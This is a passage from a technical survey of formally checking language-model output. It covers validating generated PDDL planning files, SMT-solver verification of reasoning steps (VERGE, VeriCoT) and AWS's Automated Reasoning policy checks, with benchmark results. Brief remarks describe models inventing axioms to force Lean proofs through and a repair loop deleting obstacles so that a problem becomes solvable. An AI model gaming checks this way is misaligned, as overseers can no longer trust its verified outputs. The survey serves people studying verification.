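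f(s₁) = s₂ and f(G₁) = G₂.

Their program tests this in three steps:

1. It turns the starting state and the goal of each file into graphs. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and edges link each fact to its objects. Labels on the edges record the order of the objects, so that "C on A" differs from "A on C".
2. It completes the goals by adding facts that must hold in every reachable goal state. In a world with only two blocks, "A on B" already implies that B is on the table, A is clear and the hand is empty, so a goal that lists all four facts is equivalent. With a third block none of this follows, because C could be on A, under B or in the hand.
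3. It joins each starting graph to its goal graph and looks for a matching between the two results that preserves every label.

In the example, the correct starting graph has a node for "C on A" and the generated one has no "on" node. No matching exists, so the program rejects the file. Some requests, such as "build a tower of three", don't name particular blocks. For these, the program compares the starting graphs and the goal graphs separately, and any choice of blocks counts as correct.

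The second step needs hand-written rules for each domain. Zuo and colleagues supplied them for Blocksworld, Gripper (where a robot carries balls between rooms), and a simplified version of Floortile.

In the 2024 results, 96.1% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. A system that accepted every solvable file would have been wrong about nearly three quarters of the files it accepted. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, had the best score, 34.2%, after training on the benchmark's own data.

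Many of these errors, however, came from declaring types for the objects, which the Blocksworld and Gripper domain files don't use, rather than from misunderstanding the user. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored the type declarations. The 24.8% therefore reflects both misread descriptions and unneeded type declarations, which the models probably learned from other versions of the same domains in their training data.

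### Five conditions for accepting a problem file

A system in real use has no correct file to compare with and must decide on other evidence. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, built such a system and then used benchmark references to see how good its decisions were. The domain file is given, and the model writes only the problem file. The system accepts the file if it meets five conditions:

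1. A parser can read it.
2. It fits the domain file, which means that it declares every object it uses and that its facts have known names and the right number and types of arguments.
3. A planner finds a plan.
4. VAL accepts the plan.
5. A critic, which is a separate call to a language model, compares the file with the user's description and accepts it.

Only the critic uses the description to judge the file. The wrong Blocksworld file above passes the other four conditions.

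If a condition fails, the model receives the task again with its last draft, a list of faults, and an instruction to fix them with the smallest set of edits. The loop ends when the file meets all five conditions, the model returns the file unchanged, or the feedback contains nothing to act on, and it ends after three attempts at most.

Rosa and colleagues ran the system on four groups of 60 problems. One group comes from Planetarium. Two come from AutoPlanBench, which uses templates to turn existing PDDL files into English; one covers the three Planetarium domains and the other covers Depot, Logistics and Satellite. The last group consists of variants of three domains from the 2002 planning competition and uses PDDL 2.1, which extends PDDL with durations and numerical quantities.

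Afterwards they compared the files with the references in two ways. Planetarium's equivalence test works only for its own three domains. An exact match, which they could compute everywhere, requires the same objects, starting facts, goal facts and quantity to optimise, apart from names and order. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and an appendix adds GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. These are the final percentages without a solved example in the prompt:

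| Problems | Result | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | Accepted | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | Equivalent to reference | 26.7 | 93.2 | 100 |
| | Exact match | 20.0 | 81.4 | 76.7 |
| AutoPlanBench, same domains | Accepted | 77.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| | Equivalent to reference | 84.2 | 100 | 100 |
| | Exact match | 84.2 | 98.3 | 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, other domains | Accepted | 41.7 | 100 | 93.2 |
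| | Exact match | 56.7 | 66.7 | 61.0 |
| PDDL 2.1 | Accepted | 50.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| | Exact match | 0 | 6.7 | 25.0 |

On the Planetarium problems, the system accepted 30 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 files, but only 16 of the 60 were equivalent to the reference, so at least 14 of the accepted files were wrong by this test. GPT-5.5 completed 59 problems. The system accepted all of them, including four that were not equivalent to the reference, and a user would have had no sign that these four differed from the other 55.

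The strongest models have largely closed the 2024 gap on these three domains. Before repair, 93.2% of GPT-5.5's Planetarium files and 96.7% of Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the reference. The range of 24.8% to 34.2% that Dantas and colleagues cite for translation into PDDL is out of date for such models. But the descriptions in these benchmarks are formal and close to the structure of PDDL, while those from real users are less orderly.

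### When a mismatch is not a mistake

A planning problem can often be written correctly in more than one way. Rosa and colleagues stress that a file can fail the exact match and still represent the task properly. They report that Opus 4.7 failed the exact match on 14 of the 60 Planetarium problems, but all 60 files passed the equivalence test.

No equivalence test exists for the other AutoPlanBench domains, but one result suggests that many mismatches there are harmless too. With one solved example from the same domain in the prompt, GPT-5.5's rate of exact matches rose from 66.7% to 98.3%. The example couldn't tell the model anything about the new problem's blocks or trucks. It mainly showed how the benchmark writes such problems down. (Opus 4.7 gained much less from the example, going from 61.0% to 66.7%.)

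The PDDL 2.1 figures are the hardest to interpret. The system accepted 59 of GPT-5.5's 60 files, and 55 of those 59 were not exact matches. At most 55 accepted files were therefore wrong, and the true number could be far lower. Some accepted files did contain errors, however. In one GPT-4.1-mini case, the description required a planetary rover to collect and report a soil sample while minimising the number of recharges. The generated file had the right goal but no instruction to minimise anything. All five conditions still held, including the critic's approval, because any plan that collects and reports the sample is valid however often the rover recharges.

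The system also rejected correct files. For GPT-4.1-mini on the other AutoPlanBench domains, 18.3% of files matched the reference exactly but failed at least one of the five conditions. Repair reduced the number of exact matches there from 40 to 34 of 60. In one correct file, a crate was both "clear" and on another crate, which the critic flagged as a contradiction. In that domain, "clear" means only that nothing lies on top of the crate.

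### When the model also writes the rules

A wrong fact in a problem file affects one problem, whereas a wrong action in a domain file affects every problem that uses it. *ALPSBench* tested the harder task of writing domain files, using 24 new domains that Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote by hand because models may have memorised the usual ones. Nine models received descriptions of the types, facts and actions and had to write each action's preconditions and effects. The models included GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but none of today's strongest.

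In one domain, firefighters clear a building, and a firefighter who has picked up debris must put it down before moving on. If the model omits this precondition, a planner may produce a plan in which a firefighter moves on while still carrying the debris, and VAL will accept it because the generated rules allow it.

To find such errors, Tantakoun and colleagues executed plans in both directions. Plans made with the generated domain must work in the reference domain, and plans made with the reference domain must work in the generated one:

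| Generated plan works in reference domain | Reference plan works in generated domain | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The domains agree on these plans |
| no | yes | Generated domain is too permissive |
| yes | no | Generated domain is too restrictive |
| no | no | Incompatible |

Testing in both directions is necessary because testing only reference plans would miss the omission. A reference plan in which the firefighter puts the debris down first also works under the faulty rules.

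The test for the 16 easier domains used up to 100 plans for each of two problems and required every plan to pass in both directions. GPT-5-mini did best, passing on 5 of the 16 domains. The planner could not handle the eight hardest domains, whose actions have effects that depend on circumstances, so these got a lighter test with four problems each. GPT-OSS:120B did best there, passing in both directions on 34.4% of the problems. The most common fault across all models was a domain that was too permissive.

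This is also the fault that a planner is least likely to expose. Deleting a precondition never invalidates a plan, because every action that was possible before is still possible. If the only test is whether a plan exists, rules with missing preconditions therefore pass more easily than strict ones. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use such a test in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, where they stop repairing a generated domain as soon as one planner finds a plan for a single problem. Their method has the advantage of needing no reference domain, but a domain in which firefighters can walk around with debris would pass easily.

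Missing preconditions may be so common because descriptions usually cover what an action does but leave its conditions implicit. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu suggest this explanation in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, where they found that nine models reproduced the effects of actions better than their preconditions across about 100 other domains.

### Running accepted plans in a simulator

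*LAPI(S)2*, a demonstration by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues at ICAPS 2026, the main conference on automated planning, tested whether plans that VAL accepts also work under the reference rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both files from ordinary language for 20 problems in each of seven competition domains. VAL accepted a plan for every problem, but only 73% of those plans succeeded in a simulator that applies the reference rules.

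Results varied widely around the 73% average. In Blocksworld, Barman (mixing drinks) and Grippers, 90% of the plans ran, compared with 45% in Tyreworld (changing wheels) and 35% in Storage. The average also reflects help that an ordinary user would not have, because the system used feedback from the simulator to improve its files. However, some good plans may have failed because a language model wrongly translated the names in the generated files into the simulator's names.

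Musumeci and colleagues also report that no plan from any competing system ran in the simulator, but this comparison is questionable. One competitor, LLM+P, received the reference domain file and wrote only the problem file. Plans made under the reference rules should often run in a simulator of those rules, so a 0% result probably comes more from the set-up, perhaps from mismatched names, than from the plans.

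### Checks that work without a reference

Comparing graphs, executing plans both ways and running them in a reference simulator all require a correct formal model of the task, and a user who had one would not need a language model to write it. These methods can show how reliable a language model is on benchmarks, but they can't check the file it has just written for a new problem. *SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses two-way execution to evaluate generated domains for drones, notes that many automatic feedback systems also assume access to the true environment.

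Even with a reference, executing plans both ways tests only the plans that are run. Two domains can agree on 200 plans and differ on the next one. A simulator may also have incomplete rules, and it needs the right starting state. If the simulator in the Blocksworld example took its starting state from the model's file, C would be missing from the simulator too, and the two-step plan would run without error.

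Some remedies need no reference. Musumeci and colleagues lock the starting state during repair so that the model cannot remove an obstacle to make an unsolvable problem solvable. In the Blocksworld example, this would stop the model from adding "A is clear" to a file that lacks "C on A". But it would also stop the model from adding the missing "C on A", because locking preserves any errors already in the starting state.

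If a database already holds the relevant facts, as it could in a warehouse that tracks its crates, a program can write the starting state so that the model writes only the goal. The starting state would then be as accurate as the database, but the goal could still differ from what the user wants.

A second model acting as critic can at least compare the file with the user's description. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the GPT-4.1-mini critic's decisions by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as random guessing would get right. Three of the 12 files the critic had accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The sample is small and the model is weak, but the critic in the GPT-5.5 run also accepted the four Planetarium files that were not equivalent to the reference.

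The critic's instructions may contribute to this, because they tell it to accept any file that passes the automatic checks unless it can identify a concrete contradiction or omission. This reduces false alarms but makes the critic lenient in the cases where nothing else can catch the error.

Omissions are particularly hard for models to spot. Tantakoun and colleagues inserted errors into correct actions and asked nine models about them. Without examples in the prompt, the models answered 83.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the possible error was an added fact, but only 70.5% when it was a missing one. When they had to name the missing fact, they were right 44.5% of the time. They also reported errors that weren't there in 17.5% of all yes-or-no answers, and missed real errors in 4.6%.

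That leaves the user, who knows what the description was supposed to mean, to check the problem file. In the tests by Rosa and colleagues, the files for the Planetarium domains had 13 starting facts on average and 57 at most, so a careful reader could check most of them line by line. The reader has to know the conventions, such as what "clear" means for a stacked crate, and look for missing lines. Rosa and colleagues suggest having the system explain the file to the user in a dialogue. The user would then not need to read PDDL, but the explanation would be another translation that could go wrong.

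Reading the plan may reveal some mistakes more quickly than reading the file. A user who knows that C is on A will probably wonder why a plan to move A never mentions C. This works for two steps and three blocks, but it becomes less dependable when the plan has hundreds of steps or when the user is relying on the planner to account for an obstacle such as a closed road.

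## Checking reasoning steps translated into logic

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and a solver can test whether each reason follows from the given facts and rules. As with generated planning problems, a model first has to translate the facts, rules and reasons into a formal language.

### Solvers that answer and solvers that check

In 2023, three systems used a solver or theorem prover to produce the answer itself. In Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, a language model translates the question into logic, a solver runs on the translation, and the model can repair formulas that fail. In SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, the model writes constraints for a satisfiability solver. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, pairs the model with a prover for first-order logic, the logic of statements about "all" and "some".

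In this design, a bad translation leads to a wrong answer or no answer. In *VERGE*, Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026) re-ran two of the systems, Logic-LM and LINC, with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used the FOLIO benchmark, which asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some English premises. The model got 70.4% right by reasoning in prose, 71.6% with Logic-LM and 65.2% with LINC.

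In more recent systems, the model answers first and the solver then checks the answer. If the translation fails, the system still has an answer, but it is unchecked. If the solver's result conflicts with the answer, the model can try again. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct when the same model writes both the answer and the translation, as is often the case, because it can misinterpret a premise the same way in both.

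### How VERGE checks an answer

VERGE checks an answer claim by claim:

1. The model lists the people, things and quantities in the question, which become the vocabulary for the formulas.
2. It answers the question and splits the answer into atomic claims. Each must make sense alone, so "he" becomes a name.
3. It assigns each claim a type. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of language-model judges.
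4. For each claim that goes to Z3, the model writes three translations, and at least two must be logically equivalent.
5. Z3 tests the claim against the translated premises, after a check that the premises are consistent among themselves. The claim can turn out to be entailed, contradictory, possible (neither of the two) or unknown.
6. The system scores the answer and either accepts it or sends the model feedback for another round.

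VERGE checks whether two translations φ₁ and φ₂ are equivalent by asserting ¬(φ₁ ↔ φ₂) and using the solver to search for a situation in which they differ. If the solver returns "unsat", they are equivalent. "If P then Q" and "not P, or Q" pass this test, although a text comparison would treat them as different. The test can't detect a misreading that both translations share. If confidence is low, the model may revise a formula, but the new version must entail the old one. This rule lets the model add something the formula left out, but prevents it from correcting a formula that asserts too much.

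An entailed claim scores 1.0, a claim that the judges support 0.9, a possible claim 0.7 and a contradictory one 0. With m for the mean of these scores and s for their standard deviation, the answer's score is

S = m × max(0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01)).

VERGE accepts an answer if the answer's claims are consistent with one another and its score S is at least 0.75. An answer consisting only of claims that the judges support scores 0.9, so VERGE can accept an answer even if the solver has proved none of its claims.

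### Three claims about a party guest

One of the published examples has five premises. Every guest at a party drinks wine or beer, guests who drink wine eat cheese, nobody who eats cheese likes fish, Alan is a guest, and Alan likes fish. Applied to Alan, they become:

```
(declare-const wine Bool)
(declare-const beer Bool)
(declare-const cheese Bool)
(declare-const fish Bool)
(assert (or wine beer))
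(assert (=> wine cheese))
(assert (=> cheese (not fish)))
(assert fish)
```

These premises are satisfiable, for instance if Alan drinks beer, likes fish and has neither wine nor cheese. Suppose a model argues: "Alan drinks beer. He eats cheese with it. So this is a good party for him."

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alan drinks beer | Premises and "not beer": unsat | Entailed |
| Alan eats cheese | Premises and "cheese": unsat | Contradictory |
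| It is a good party for Alan | No formula for "good party" | Goes to the judges |

The first claim holds because without beer Alan would drink wine, so he would eat cheese and not like fish, which contradicts the last premise. The second fails because eating cheese rules out liking fish. The third is an evaluation, so the solver has nothing definite to test. If the judges support the third claim, the three scores are 1.0, 0 and 0.9, and S is about 0.32. VERGE rejects the answer and prompts the model to drop or change the claim about cheese.

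Feedback is harder to produce when each claim is possible alone but the claims conflict with one another. VERGE then looks for a minimal correction set, which is a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent, and where putting any one of them back would cause a conflict again. Finding the smallest such set among 20 claims could take about a million solver calls. VERGE instead goes through the claims once, in order of decreasing confidence, and keeps each claim that is consistent with those already kept. This takes 20 calls but may remove three claims when removing two would be enough. The order also determines which of two conflicting claims is removed.

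Another published example shows how an incomplete formalization can go unnoticed. Three houses stand in a row, with blue immediately to the right of red and green somewhere to the left of blue. The model first answers "red, blue, green", and VERGE rates "red is first" as possible. But if red is first, blue is second, so green must also be first. A formalization that gave each house its own position would have refuted the claim, so this one evidently lacked that rule. After feedback, the model gives the correct order, green, red, blue. VERGE labels all three positions "entailed", but the solver result shown for them is "sat", which shows only that the order is possible.

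### How much the solver contributes

Singh and colleagues tested VERGE with two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowing three rounds per question. For GPT-OSS-120B they also ran a version without the solver, in which the judges handled every claim. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Prose reasoning, one pass | VERGE, judges only | VERGE, complete |
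|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter (generated facts and rules) | 52.4 | 75.8 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT (law-school admission puzzles) | 87.8 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 38.4 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.2 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

The jump from 32.0% to 84.7% on FOLIO looks like the best result, but 32.0% is about what guessing among three answers would achieve, so something probably went wrong in the baseline. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. The solver adds only 3.9 points on FOLIO but 20.8 on ZebraLogic, where every clue is a strict constraint. Across the six benchmarks, removing it costs 13.4 points on average. (Singh and colleagues give the loss as 22.8%, which is the average of the relative drops.)

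The figures for GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model, support the same reading of the FOLIO result. Only about 30% of its formal code was valid, and claims whose code fails go to the judges. It still scored 89.2% on FOLIO with VERGE, more than either of the larger models. The judges were copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both GPT-OSS models had help from another model.

More detailed feedback helped on ZebraLogic, as VAL's reasons did in training. GPT-OSS-120B scored 72.5% when told only that its claims were inconsistent, 85.3% when also given the unsat core, and 91.0% with the correction set.

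Routing, or choosing whether the solver or the judges check each claim, matters most for questions that don't reduce to rules. When Singh and colleagues sent every claim to the solver, the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 30.5% to 15.2%. They also tested the routing on 54 claims, some of them deliberately misleading. For example, "The team gave 110% effort" should go to the judges, while "the score was 110 points" should go to the solver. The model routed 94% of the claims correctly, which is encouraging, but the sample was small and two of the researchers labelled it themselves.

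### VeriCoT and the premises nobody stated

People leave obvious premises out of their arguments, and so do language models. A solver that knows only the stated premises will find that many sensible steps don't follow. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, therefore have a model look for the missing premises while the solver goes through the argument one step at a time:

1. The model translates the step into SMT-LIB, using the vocabulary of earlier steps and adding new terms if necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the step is **untranslatable**.
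2. If the statements established so far rule the step out, it is a **contradiction**.
3. If they entail it, the step passes.
4. Otherwise the model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with what is already established. If the remaining premises make the step follow, it passes and they join the list. If not, the step is **ungrounded**.

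In the main example, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model's argument first restates these facts, which VeriCoT finds in the question. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing so far relates ages to birth years, so the model supplies a premise from common sense:

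age(x, y) ≤ y − birth year(x).

This gives 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the step passes. The third step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the document's higher limit of 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows from the earlier steps.

Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had been that Charlie is at most 15, the same premise would have contradicted it. This is a mistake, because an age of 14 is both at most 15 and at most 18. The step would contradict the premises only if another premise set a minimum age above 15, for example the current year minus the birth year minus one. Without such a premise, the step would be ungrounded.

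The label can also depend on which premises the model has translated. In a ProofWriter problem about animals, one step asserted that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. VeriCoT labeled this step ungrounded, but it was false, because the problem states that the rabbit eats the dog. The model's final answer, that the mouse visits the rabbit, was still correct.

A single phrase can make a step untranslatable. One argument about tax law included the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT could not express as a formula because it stated only a possibility. The model removed the phrase, which the argument didn't need, and the new version passed.

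### Steps that pass for the wrong reason

The animal example has a subtler problem. Its last step was that the mouse visits the rabbit, but the formula in the published trace means "if the mouse is big and everything big visits the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit". This is true in every possible situation, so it would pass with no premises, and the solver approved the step without establishing that the mouse is big or that it visits anything. The conclusion does follow from the problem's rules, but the formula would have passed even if the conclusion didn't follow.

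Another danger is that the premises the model adds may be false. Suppose the question is about 2027 instead of 2023. Charlie turns 22 that year, so he is too old for benefits all year. A model could still generate the step "Charlie is under 21" and add the premise "anyone who lives with a parent is under 21" to support it.

The solver already has the premise that Charlie is at most 2027 − 2005 = 22 years old. Being under 21 is consistent with that, so the solver doesn't discard the new premise. Since Charlie lives with Bob, the new premise entails that he is under 21. The document's rule then entails that he qualifies, which is wrong even though every step passes.

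A minimum-age premise would expose the error, because Charlie would have to be at least 21. But VeriCoT looks for premises that support a step, and a minimum age does not support this one.

VeriCoT lists the supplied premises in plain English, and a user who reads "anyone who lives with a parent is under 21" will probably object. The system can also use a second language model to judge the premises, though its judgments are not proof. In the tests, that model rated 83.9% to 93.0% of the commonsense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset. The lowest rate was on a tax-law dataset, where it rated about one premise in six unacceptable.

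### What a passed argument predicts

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, on biomedical questions from BioASQ and on tax-law questions from SARA, part of LegalBench. The first of three baselines was Explanation-Refiner, which repairs explanations with a theorem prover. The second translated each argument directly into SMT-LIB without looking for missing premises, and the third was VeriCoT with its premise search switched off.

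| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Arguments that passed VeriCoT | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Highest pass rate among baselines | 14.8% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Correct answers overall | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct among those that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct among those that failed (calculated) | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The premise search is clearly worthwhile, since without it VeriCoT passed only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the arguments. On ProofWriter, a pass is a good sign that the answer is right. On the other two datasets, it is much weaker evidence. Only about 86 biomedical and 56 tax-law arguments passed, so chance could explain the differences between the last two rows. A failed check is poor evidence of a wrong answer on these datasets, because about four in five of the answers whose arguments fail are correct.

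Feng and colleagues also showed the model its errors and let it rewrite its reasoning. The pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, which is useful for anyone who wants to inspect the arguments. The share of correct answers hardly changed, going from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA.

### Why translation helped on ProofWriter and hurt on FOLIO

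Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, compared prose reasoning with translation on the same questions. In one condition a model answered directly, and in the other it wrote an SMT-LIB program and Z3 produced the answer. They report that translation changed accuracy by +34.8% on ProofWriter and −44.5% on FOLIO. Both figures are percentage points, and they come from different models:

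| Model | ProofWriter, prose | ProofWriter, Z3 | FOLIO, prose | FOLIO, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 93.3 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 | 49.4 | 92.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0 | 66.6 | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 73.2 |

With Z3, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's score rose from 40.6% to 75.4%, a relative increase of 86%, while o3-mini's fell from 94.5% to 50.0%, a relative decrease of 47%. These two results are extremes. All five models did worse on FOLIO with Z3, but only three did better on ProofWriter, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 44.9 points there.

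The results depend partly on how much each model could improve. The two Gemini models did poorly on ProofWriter when reasoning in prose, so an exact solver could correct many deduction errors. On FOLIO, every model already scored at least 90% in prose, and translation mostly added new sources of error.

The language of the two benchmarks also matters. A typical ProofWriter rule is "if something is green then it visits the dog", which converts almost word for word into a formula. FOLIO's English is more natural and leaves more unstated. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, describe a problem in which a competitor won at a certain place and an event was held there. The solver needs a rule connecting these facts to conclude that the competitor won at the event, but a human reader supplies that rule without noticing. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a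 design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

Consistent vocabulary is also harder to maintain in FOLIO. If one premise uses the predicate "works hard" and the next uses "is hardworking", the solver treats them as unrelated and a valid conclusion no longer follows. Ganguly and colleagues found that where reasoning in prose did better than Z3, the Z3 approach typically missed correct conclusions, which fits this kind of error.

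### What newer models have changed

Later results on FOLIO, however, favor Z3 code over prose. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 150 of 203 problems correctly in prose (73.9%) and 176 with Z3 code (86.7%). Accuracy improved most on conclusions that the premises rule out, from 44.3% to 77.0%.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write FOLIO problems and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Among the attempts that compiled, 85.3% and 86.6% of the answers were correct. A model called DeepSeek-R1 had managed only 52.0% with Z3 in 2025, so the improvement isn't due only to newer models. In the Lean set-up, the model saw worked examples and could revise its code after errors. It also chose its own answer, so it could use prose reasoning to decide what to prove. (Models sometimes invent axioms to complete a proof,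 which a correct answer can hide.)

The firmer finding is that accuracy on FOLIO through a formal language has risen from between 50% and 73% to about 86%. These results don't show that the solver now beats prose reasoning on the benchmark in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower in prose than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had in 2025, so the test conditions must have differed. The 2026 studies also used corrected versions of the benchmark, and even in the revised version, Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label.

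*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked each reasoning step while the model was still writing and sent failed steps back to the model. On ProofWriter, GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 100% reasoning in prose without a solver and 99.5% with the checks. The older GPT-4o-mini improved from 54.3% to 79.9%. On FOLIO, as with VeriCoT, more checkable reasoning didn't mean more correct answers. The checks reduced the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that the solver couldn't confirm from 75.6% to 27.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 79.3% to 77.6%.

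Small models can also learn to use a solver better. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, to solve problems with Z3. They trained smaller models on the attempts that reached the right answer with a working, non-trivial formalization, and then trained them to prefer those attempts to weaker ones. The share of ProofWriter problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved correctly in all four of its attempts rose from 7.4% before training to 92.6% after.

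The training also changed how the model used Z3. The share of its solver calls that returned "unsat" rose from 12.3% to 35.3%, as the model more often tested a conclusion by asserting its negation, and the share that returned errors fell from 41.3% to 19.0%. But the test for whether a formalization is grounded in the problem relies on matching pieces of text, so a formula that puts the right names in the wrong relation could still pass.

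## Checking chatbot answers against company policies at Amazon

VERGE and VeriCoT translate the premises afresh for every question. A company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions about one refund policy can instead translate the policy once, have its staff correct the translation, and check every answer against the result. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work this way, and they are the main commercial use of an SMT solver on chatbot answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, previewed them in December 2024 and released them in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. (A newer service, Greenlight, applies automated reasoning to the rules for what AI agents may do, and was still in preview in December, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*.)

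*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the checks work and reports Amazon's own tests of them.

### Turning a policy into a policy model

Their running example is a park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount. Anyone who gets a discount also pays a $10 processing fee.
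- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in fives. Using any of them caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The policy model for this text consists of typed variables, each with a description in English, and rules in SMT-LIB. Two of the rules are:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
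(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

The first sets the low-season price, and the second limits credits to half of the fee. Rules can contain numbers, true-or-false variables and fixed lists of values, but not statements about "every x", which are hard for solvers to handle.

A real policy is much longer, so the software works in pieces:

1. It splits the document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalize, and writes variables and rules for them. If these contain an error, such as bad syntax, the model receives the error and tries again.
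3. The software merges variables from different passages if their meanings are close, judging closeness by comparing numerical representations of the variables. It also renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning.
4. It rewrites the rules with the merged variables, combines them and drops duplicates.

The merging step matters because a solver treats differently named variables as unrelated, as it did with "works hard" and "is hardworking" in FOLIO. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, in AWS's user guide, warns against keeping both `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. If one rule used the first name and another the second, an employee's length of service might trigger only one of them. Wrongly merging two variables would apply a rule to something that the policy treats separately.

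When An and colleagues ran the software on a 274-page document, it produced 600 data types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

The software includes several tools to help people read that many rules closely. A linter, which looks for suspicious patterns, flags unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that are unrelated to each other. Fixed templates turn the rules into structured English for people who don't read SMT-LIB, without using a language model that could distort them. A fidelity report links each rule to statements in the source document and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document.

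Users can also test the policy model by writing a question and answer with the expected result, or by having the solver generate situations that the rules allow and then judging whether each could really happen. In a demonstration with a mortgage policy, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends starting with the generated situations. These begin as formulas, so an unrealistic one points to a mistake in the policy model. A hand-written test can also fail because of a mistake in translating the question into formulas.

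All this vetting is optional, and a company can use the policy model as the software first wrote it.

### From an answer to a finding

Suppose a senior wants to visit the park in the low season with a budget of $35.40, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a claim C, using the policy model's variables. P consists of three premises: the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and the available money is 35.4. C is "not isEntryAllowed".

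A solver then compares the translations. The confidence in a pair of P and C is the share of translations that entail "if P then C" without ruling out P. The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P entails "if P then C" for any C. If all three models produce the pair above, its confidence is 1. If one of them produces the claim "isEntryAllowed" instead, the original pair has a confidence of 2/3 and the other has 1/3. By default, all three translations must agree.

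VERGE also compares three translations, but the same model writes all three. Different models are less likely to misread the text in the same way, although they still can, especially if a variable's description is misleading.

The solver tests each pair that passes against the policy model M. In the table, ⊨ means "entails", and the findings appear in the order in which the system considers them:

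| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | Text or translation exceeds the size limit | No result |
| Translation ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | The models read the text differently |
| No translations | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | No result for that text |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the policy model |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The claim must be false |
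| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The claim must be true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | The claim could be true or false |

Testing for Impossible before Valid prevents vacuous results.

When an answer contains several claims, its overall result is the worst finding among them. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks never block an answer themselves, so the customer's application has to act on the finding. AWS recommends showing Valid answers to the user and withholding Invalid ones. For Satisfiable answers, the application can add the missing condition, ask the user about it or include a caveat.

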